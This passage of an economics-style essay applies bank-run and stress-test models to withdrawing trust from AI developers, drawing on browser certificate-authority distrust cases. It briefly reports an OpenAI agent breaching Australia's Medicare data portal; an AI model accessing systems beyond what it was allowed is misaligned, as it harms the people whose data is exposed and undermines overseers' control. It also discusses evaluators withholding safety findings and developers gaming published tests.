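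Australia reacted most seriously. An OpenAI agent breached a data portal of Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme, in June, but the government did not learn of it until September. The prime minister said the direct effects were minor but called the incident "completely unacceptable". By November the government was planning tougher AI rules, as Information Age reported in *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026).

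The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) confirmed in mid-October that it had subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic over possible breaches of consumer protection law. CBS News reported that the agency had asked for documents on safety incidents and safeguards. The investigation had begun over the summer, so the October disclosures cannot have prompted it. Later in October, according to Axios, the FTC demanded testimony from Anthropic's executives and said that people at other AI companies had received similar demands.

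No rush to withdraw followed the incidents. By early December, no government appears to have banned OpenAI's products over them. OpenAI had reported 1.2 billion weekly users on 29 September, up from more than 800 million a year earlier. But that figure predates the October disclosures, and it counts people, whereas companies and governments are the most likely to react to a security breach. Fortune carried reports in December that OpenAI's revenue growth was stagnating, but competition could explain that just as well.

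The episode is evidence against the claim that fear of a rush to withdraw keeps developers silent, because OpenAI published a long list of embarrassing failures even though most of its customers could leave easily. Fear may still delay disclosure. Australia had to wait about three months to hear of a breach of its own system, though OpenAI may have taken that long to notice and investigate it rather than delayed for fear of the reaction. We can't tell from the published cases how many incidents OpenAI or its rivals kept to themselves.

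The reactions should also influence what developers disclose. They will have seen that publishing many incidents did not drive customers away, and that the FTC investigated Anthropic as well as OpenAI, so saying less may offer little protection. Australia's anger was partly about the delay, which gives developers a reason to tell affected governments sooner. But Amazon's report on Fable 5 may have discouraged disclosure, since a single reported weakness led to the shutdown of two models within days.

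### When each side is right

The threat of withdrawal improves safety only if careless developers are more likely to collapse than careful ones. Suppose care raises a developer's strength from 0.6 to 0.8, perhaps because a careful developer has fewer claims to pay and more loyal investors. The table applies the earlier threshold model, with each institution's private evidence typically off by 0.25. In the rows with public news, the news is a quarter as precise as that evidence and affects both developers equally.

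| Cost of leaving (*c*) | Public news about AI | Threshold | Careful developer (0.8) | Careless developer (0.6) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | None | 0.90 | Collapses | Collapses |
| 0.3 | None | 0.70 | Survives | Collapses |
| 0.5 | None | 0.50 | Survives | Survives |
| 0.3 | Very good | 0.56 | Survives | Survives |
| 0.3 | Very bad | 0.94 | Collapses | Collapses |

A developer's care determines whether it survives or collapses only when *c* is 0.3 and there is no public news. Institutions abandon both developers if they lose very little by leaving compared with the loss they avoid, and abandon neither if they lose a lot. General news about AI causes the same two failures even when *c* is suitable, much as Eisenbach found for banks in good and bad years.

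Better private evidence about each developer strengthens the case that sudden withdrawal disciplines developers. With ten equal institutions and a typical error of 0.25, trust in the careful developer would still collapse through bad luck about one time in ten. That rises to about one in five if the typical error is 0.5, and falls to almost zero if it is 0.05. Easier checking therefore makes carelessness unprofitable and makes institutions less likely to abandon a careful developer by mistake.

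The table also holds only if careful developers are better able to survive a withdrawal, but a rich owner can keep a careless developer going, and heavy debts can sink a careful one. Institutions must also be leaving because of safety concerns. The Pentagon's exclusion of Anthropic instead gave other developers a reason to put fewer limits on military use.

An overseer's reputation matters most when *c* is low, because admitting a mistake is then most likely to start a rush. A highly trusted evaluator can still withdraw an approval openly, and the threat of losing approval will discipline developers. An evaluator with a middling reputation has more reason to keep quiet, and developers who realise this will be less afraid of losing its approval. Many AI evaluators are only a few years old and are probably in this position. They could improve their reputations by showing that they regularly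 find faults that weaker evaluators miss, so that users come to see a withdrawn approval as a sign of competence.

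## Arrangements that change the threshold

In the basic model, a system collapses if its strength is below 1 − *c*, where *c* is the cost of leaving divided by the loss that leaving avoids. Contracts and rules can change either the cost or the loss. They can also make a system stronger, change the accuracy of the evidence about it, or determine who acts first. Banks and browser makers have tried several such arrangements. The AI versions described here extrapolate from that experience and use invented numbers.

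### A second supplier

A company can sign up with a second AI supplier and regularly send it some work to check that it could take over. Leaving the main supplier then costs less, which protects the customer but makes collapse more likely. In the earlier example, the threshold rises from 0.7 to 0.9 when *c* falls from 0.3 to 0.1.

The threshold falls instead if the backup reduces the loss from a collapse by a larger proportion than it reduces the cost of switching. The table compares institutions' average costs in each case. These averages apply if every strength between 0 and 1 is equally likely and institutions' evidence is so accurate that nearly all of them leave in time when a system is below the threshold.

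| Arrangement | Cost of switching | Loss in a collapse | Threshold | Average cost to an institution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No backup | 3 | 10 | 0.70 | 2.1 |
| Easier switching only | 1 | 10 | 0.90 | 0.9 |
| Tested backup | 1 | 2 | 0.50 | 0.5 |
| Emergency backup, no easier to switch to | 3 | 4 | 0.25 | 0.75 |

Even when easier switching makes collapse more common, institutions are better off on average because they lose so much less each time they leave. The extra collapses harm the developer and any customers without a backup.

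These benefits depend on the backup having enough capacity. Suppose 100 customers all name the same rival as their backup, and it can take only 40 of them. Each then has a reason to leave before the others, as depositors do in a bank run. AI customers otherwise don't have that reason. Customers can avoid this rush by choosing different backups or reserving capacity, but they then pay for capacity they rarely use. The backup should also come from another developer. During the Fable 5 shutdown, customers could fall back on an older Anthropic model, which would not have helped if Anthropic had failed.

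### How browsers withdraw trust from certificate authorities

Makers of web browsers have long experience of withdrawing trust from companies that millions of others rely on. A website proves its identity with a certificate, a digital document issued by a company called a certificate authority. Each browser has a list of the authorities it accepts. If the browser's maker removes an authority from the list, visitors to websites that use its certificates see a warning page. The websites must then find another authority, whatever they think of the old one, so for them this is a directed withdrawal.

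In 2011 attackers obtained false certificates from DigiNotar, a Dutch certificate authority. Mozilla, maker of the Firefox browser, removed DigiNotar completely and without a transition period. Mozilla's *DigiNotar Removal Follow Up* (2011) explains that DigiNotar had discovered some of the false certificates six weeks earlier without telling Mozilla. Attackers were already using the certificates. DigiNotar eventually confirmed more than 200, but its records were too poor to establish the full number. Microsoft, Google and Apple also took action, according to CISA's *Fraudulent DigiNotar SSL Certificate* (2011).

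Earlier that year, another authority, Comodo, had also issued false certificates. Mozilla blocked only those certificates, because Comodo had contained the problem and reported it immediately. This difference in treatment gives authorities a reason to disclose their mistakes.

Later withdrawals were more gradual.

| Authority | Existing certificates | New certificates | Notice for existing customers |
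|---|---|---|---|
| DigiNotar, 2011 | Lost trust immediately | Refused immediately | None |
| Symantec, 2017–18 | Lost trust in April or October 2018 | Refused if its old systems issued them after 1 December 2017 | 7 to 13 months |
| Entrust, 2024 | Stayed valid until they expired | Refused by Chrome after 11 November and by Firefox after 30 November | Four months or more before they had to switch |

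Symantec had let other organisations issue certificates without proper oversight, according to Google's *Chrome's Plan to Distrust Symantec Certificates* (2017). Chrome first stopped accepting the oldest certificates, which Chromium's *Symantec Legacy PKI* describes as the most at risk. Google had proposed August 2017 for this step and Mozilla had proposed late 2017, but the final plan gave websites until April 2018. Symantec decided to sell its certificate business to a competitor, DigiCert, instead of rebuilding it.

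Entrust's customers had an easier transition because their existing certificates remained valid. According to Google's *Sustaining Digital Certificate Security* (2024), Entrust had spent six years breaking rules and failing to deliver promised improvements. Entrust's *Thoughts on the Google Chrome Announcement* (2024) blamed a misreading of industry requirements and said the further errors the company made while trying to fix the problem were unrelated to security. If so, leaving old certificates in use for another year posed little danger.

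Google treated two more authorities, Chunghwa Telecom and Netlock, the same way in 2025 (Google, *Sustaining Digital Certificate Security*, 2025). Under Google's *Chrome Root Program Policy, Version 1.8* (2026), this is now the usual method of phasing out an authority. For some violations, the policy sets the cut-off date at 90 days after Google detects the problem.

A phase-out protects websites better than it protects the authority. Symantec left the certificate business, and Entrust arranged for another authority, SSL.com, to issue certificates to applicants that Entrust vetted. In the model, a phase-out mainly reduces the loss from a collapse and does less to prevent one.

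It can also fail when other software doesn't apply the same rule. Many programs besides Firefox use Mozilla's list of authorities. In *The Entrust Distrust Will Be More Disruptive Than Intended*, Ayer (2024) found that most of the prominent ones would ignore the cut-off date and continue to accept new Entrust certificates, while some would reject even the old ones. Ayer also pointed out that Firefox relied on the issue date written in the certificate, which a dishonest authority could falsify. Chrome used the timestamps in public logs of new certificates, and those timestamps are harder to backdate.

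### What a phased withdrawal of an AI system would look like

A regulator could stop a developer from accepting new customers after a set date but let existing customers continue until a later one. It could also end the riskiest uses first, as Chrome did with Symantec. A hospital might have a week to stop using a system for diagnosis but six months to replace it for writing letters.

The developer would also have time to adjust. In the earlier example, each of 100 customers brings in 0.6 after the cost of serving them, and monitoring costs 30. When Entrust lost its place, a certificate could last at most 398 days. If the customers left at an even rate over that period, income would cover the full cost of monitoring for the first 199 days. An immediate ban would leave no income to pay for monitoring.

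But a phase-out is riskier for an AI model than for certificates. An old certificate from a careless authority usually still identifies the right website, whereas a fault in a model can affect every answer it gives, including answers to existing customers. Some of those customers may be the people misusing it. A phase-out is therefore more suitable when a developer provides poor support or reports late than when its model helps attackers.

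The DigiNotar case suggests that before choosing, a regulator should find out whether anyone is already exploiting the fault, and whether the developer reported it promptly and knows how far the damage extends. The regulator should also be ready to change its mind. Mozilla initially exempted certificates that DigiNotar had issued under a Dutch government programme, because the government's security team thought they were safe. It dropped the exemption a few days later, after a government audit showed that this assurance was unreliable.

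Other companies' software could cause the same trouble as it did with Entrust. If a product sends all its users' requests through one account, the AI developer may not know which users are new. A rehearsal would reveal some of these problems. Google let administrators simulate the Entrust cut-off in Chrome before it took effect, and an AI developer could let customers switch off a model for an hour to see what stops working.

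### Setting the conditions for return in advance

An institution risks less by leaving if it knows the conditions for returning, which lowers *c* and so raises the threshold. But clear conditions reduce the loss from a collapse if they make it temporary. They may also strengthen the developer by persuading investors to support it until institutions return. The overall effect could be beneficial or harmful.

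Mozilla gave Entrust a chance to keep its place before setting a cut-off date. It asked for a report by 7 June with measurable targets for moving customers to tools that replace certificates automatically (Wilson, 2024). The report did not satisfy Mozilla because, as Wilson explained in *Mozilla's Decision on Entrust's Root CA Certificates used for TLS* (2024), Entrust's new commitments were not meaningfully different from those it had made in 2020 and then broken. To regain trust, Entrust would need to account candidly for its failures, present a credible plan, and make commitments that outsiders could measure.

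These conditions are more useful than a general demand for better behaviour, but they still leave room for judgement. Google's policy has more exact requirements for new authorities. For instance, an applicant must have created its main encryption keys within the past five years and passed at least one complete outside audit. The policy has no separate conditions for an authority that has lost Chrome's trust and wants to regain it.

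An AI regulator could announce in advance which kinds of fault would lead to a suspension, who would test the repair, and how quickly it would decide after receiving the results. Anthropic had no such conditions to work towards when it lost Fable 5. But a regulator can't foresee every fault, and a developer could pass the published test without fixing the underlying problem. Published conditions therefore work best as a minimum, alongside a test the developer hasn't seen.

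### Why pauses and guarantees stop bank runs

Diamond and Dybvig show that a bank can prevent a run by announcing beforehand that it will stop paying out after a certain number of withdrawals. In the earlier example, the bank promises 1.28 to each depositor who withdraws early. If it stops after paying 40 of its 100 depositors, it has paid out 51.2 and has 48.8 left. That doubles to 97.6, giving each of the other 60 about 1.63. A patient depositor does better by waiting whatever the others do, so only the 25 who need their money early withdraw, and the bank never reaches its limit.

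Any limit from 25% to about 56% would work, but the number of people in real need can vary. If 45 people need money in a bad year and the bank stops after 40, five of them get nothing when they need it. Diamond and Dybvig cite the economists Milton Friedman and Anna Schwartz, who found that suspensions cut runs short in the United States but left people so dissatisfied that they demanded reform.

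Deposit insurance avoids this problem by promising that everyone will get paid. The government can keep the promise because it can tax people, including those who have already taken their money, after it sees how many withdrew. Insured depositors gain nothing by running, so the government may never need to pay, and in the simplest version of the model the insurance costs nothing.

A central bank's promise to lend to troubled banks has to be firm, because depositors who doubt it will lend may start a run. Diamond and Dybvig argue that this happened in the 1930s, when the US Federal Reserve lent too little.

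### Pauses and guarantees for AI

Several regulators could agree not to ban a system for two weeks while they test it together. None would then have to fear blame for being the last to act, and they would decide with better evidence. But unlike a depositor who waits, people who keep using a dangerous system can come to harm, so the regulators would need to restrict its most dangerous uses during the pause and allow an earlier ban if serious new evidence emerged.

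Guarantees can help if they reduce what customers would lose in a collapse. For example, a cloud company could promise to keep an AI system running for six months after its developer fails. If this cut the loss from a collapse from 10 to 4 and left the cost of switching at 3, *c* would rise to 0.75 and the threshold would fall to 0.25. Customers would then have little reason to leave a developer in financial trouble.

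A guarantee that an AI system is safe would work much less well than deposit insurance. Deposit insurance removes the danger in Diamond and Dybvig's model because the bank's investments carry no risk, so a run is the only danger. Promising that an AI system is safe does not make it safer, and the guarantor could only compensate victims after an accident.

A guarantee could also make accidents more likely. Suppose a developer can spend 5 on safety to reduce the chance of an accident costing 100 from 10% to 2%. The expected saving is 8, so the spending is worthwhile. If a guarantor pays four-fifths of the damage, the developer's expected saving falls to 1.6, and it does better by skipping the precaution. Customers with a guarantee would also have less reason to check the system themselves.

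Banks present a similar problem, which Diamond and Dybvig leave outside their model. If managers can choose risky loans without outsiders noticing, deposit insurance can influence their choices, so it would probably need to be combined with regulation. Diamond and Dybvig add that a failed bank's owners and managers can still be punished when deposits are insured. An AI guarantor could likewise protect customers while letting the developer's shareholders lose their money, or require the developer to pay the first part of any claim.

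If developers can choose whether to buy a guarantee, institutions may read the choice as a sign of strength or weakness, as they do with other costly defences. Requiring every developer to arrange the same guarantee would avoid this.

### How much of a test result to publish

US regulators run stress tests to see whether large banks could survive a severe recession. Publishing the results could calm investors or frighten them. *Adversarial coordination and public information design* (Inostroza and Pavan, 2025) uses a global game to study what a regulator should publish if it assumes that investors will run whenever a run is a possible outcome.

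Their approach applies to the earlier AI example, where *c* is 0.3 and private evidence is typically off by 0.25. Suppose a test can measure a system's strength exactly and there is no other public evidence. The table gives the worst outcome for each way of publishing the result.

| What the evaluator publishes | Systems that may collapse |
|---|---|
| Nothing | Weaker than 0.70 |
| The exact strength | Any that could not survive everyone leaving |
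| Pass or fail, with a pass mark of 0.30 | Weaker than 0.68 |
| Pass or fail, with a pass mark of 0.40 | Weaker than 0.40 |
| Pass or fail, with a pass mark of 0.60 | Weaker than 0.60 |

Publishing a system's exact strength gives the worst result because it returns everyone to the game in which they all know that strength and expectations alone can bring the system down.

A pass mark of 0.40 works much better. A pass rules out the weakest systems, just as surviving a first wave of withdrawals does. Whatever cutoff the others use, an institution at that cutoff then puts the chance of collapse below 30%, so it stays. A pass mark of 0.30 rules out too little, because the chance can still reach about 37%. A mark of 0.60 is stricter than necessary and fails systems that a pass could have saved from collapse.

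After an AI system passes a test, institutions may keep using it for different reasons. Those with very favorable private evidence think the system could survive almost anything, while others stay because they expect the first group to stay. Inostroza and Pavan conclude that a good bank stress test should make investors' response predictable without making them agree on how sound the bank is. A more detailed report could prevent this.

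A pass-or-fail result is the best design when an announcement never changes which of two investors is more optimistic. This condition holds for the bell-curve errors used here. In some cases, the best rule would fail a few stronger banks and pass some weaker ones to make the result harder to interpret. An AI evaluator that did this would have trouble explaining its results, and would probably lose more in credibility than it gained.

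### Whether an overseer should withhold safety evidence

A pass hides weakness, since a system of strength 0.41 gets the same result as one of 0.95. This matters little to a bank's depositors if the pass keeps the bank open, because they get their money whether the bank is weak or strong. Users of an AI system also care whether it is safe, but strength in the model means only the ability to survive withdrawals. If a pass prevents a run on an unsafe system, users stay with it and the harm lasts longer.

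This is a strong objection to withholding safety findings, and the stress-test literature contains no answer to it. An overseer that keeps them secret also risks its reputation, as with the forbearance described earlier. It seems better to publish safety faults in enough detail for users to protect themselves, leaving out only what would help attackers, and to use the simple pass only for tests of whether the developer could keep operating. For example, an evaluator could test whether a developer could still pay for monitoring after losing 40% of its customers.

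*Should Banks' Stress Test Results be Disclosed?* (Goldstein and Sapra, 2012) also favours publication overall, but warns of possible drawbacks. Investors may give a public result too much weight and gather less evidence of their own, and banks may choose investments that look good in the short term over more valuable ones. The paper suggests publishing results for the banking system as a whole instead of for each bank. For AI, an average would hide which developer has the problem, and customers might abandon careful and careless developers alike.

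Their other suggestion applies better to AI. They argue that the 2009 US bank stress test succeeded partly because supervisors said beforehand what a bank needed in order to pass, what it would have to do if it failed, and how supervisors would respond. AI evaluators could do the same, so that a failed evaluation would lead to a known repair process and institutions wouldn't have to guess what others will do.

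Publishing the test itself can encourage cheating. Leitner and Williams find in *Model Secrecy and Stress Tests* that banks game a test they can see, but may avoid socially useful investments when they can't tell what would make them fail. An AI evaluator could publish the skills and risks it measures but keep the tasks secret. This would also reduce the kind of contamination that damaged SWE-bench Verified.

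Test results can also make it harder for companies to share risks. Two banks may agree to share future losses while neither knows which will suffer them, but once a test reveals which bank is sounder, that bank will refuse. *Stress tests and information disclosure* (Goldstein and Leitner, 2018) finds that the best policy can be full, partial or no disclosure. An earlier version recommended publishing nothing in normal times and part of the results in bad times, when some disclosure may be necessary to prevent a market breakdown. This argument concerns risk sharing rather than runs, but it could matter if AI developers pooled their insurance.

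An evaluator could also wait to release information until confidence begins to fall. *Informational Puts* (Koh, Sanguanmoo and Uzui, 2024) studies an authority that stays silent as long as people make the choice it prefers, but releases partial public information if they lose faith. People can believe the authority will carry out this plan because it will still have good reason to do so when the time comes. An AI evaluator might follow this plan for evidence about a developer's finances. Doing the same for evidence about safety would mean withholding known faults until customers started to leave, which is much harder to defend.

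### More private testing

Institutions would depend less on public news if they tested AI systems themselves. In the earlier example with moderately precise public evidence (*α* = 4), suppose institutions halve the typical error in their private evidence from 0.25 to 0.125. The threshold after very good news then rises from 0.56 to 0.64, and the threshold after very bad news falls from 0.94 to 0.83. News moves the threshold only half as far, so a system of strength 0.9 survives very bad news, which it would not have done before.

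This works only if the tests are independent, since companies that buy the same report share its errors. A hospital would learn more by testing a note-taking system on recordings of its own consultations, with the patients' permission, and a bank would learn more by testing a system on its own customers' questions. Such tests would also show how well the system does the work each organisation needs.

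Testing is expensive, and many small institutions would rather rely on someone else's results. A regulator could require large users to run their own tests and help smaller ones pay for theirs. It would also need to ensure that users quickly report serious faults to the developer and to each other, even though this makes private evidence more public. If institutions shared individual faults but each reached its own overall verdict, their judgments would remain at least partly independent.
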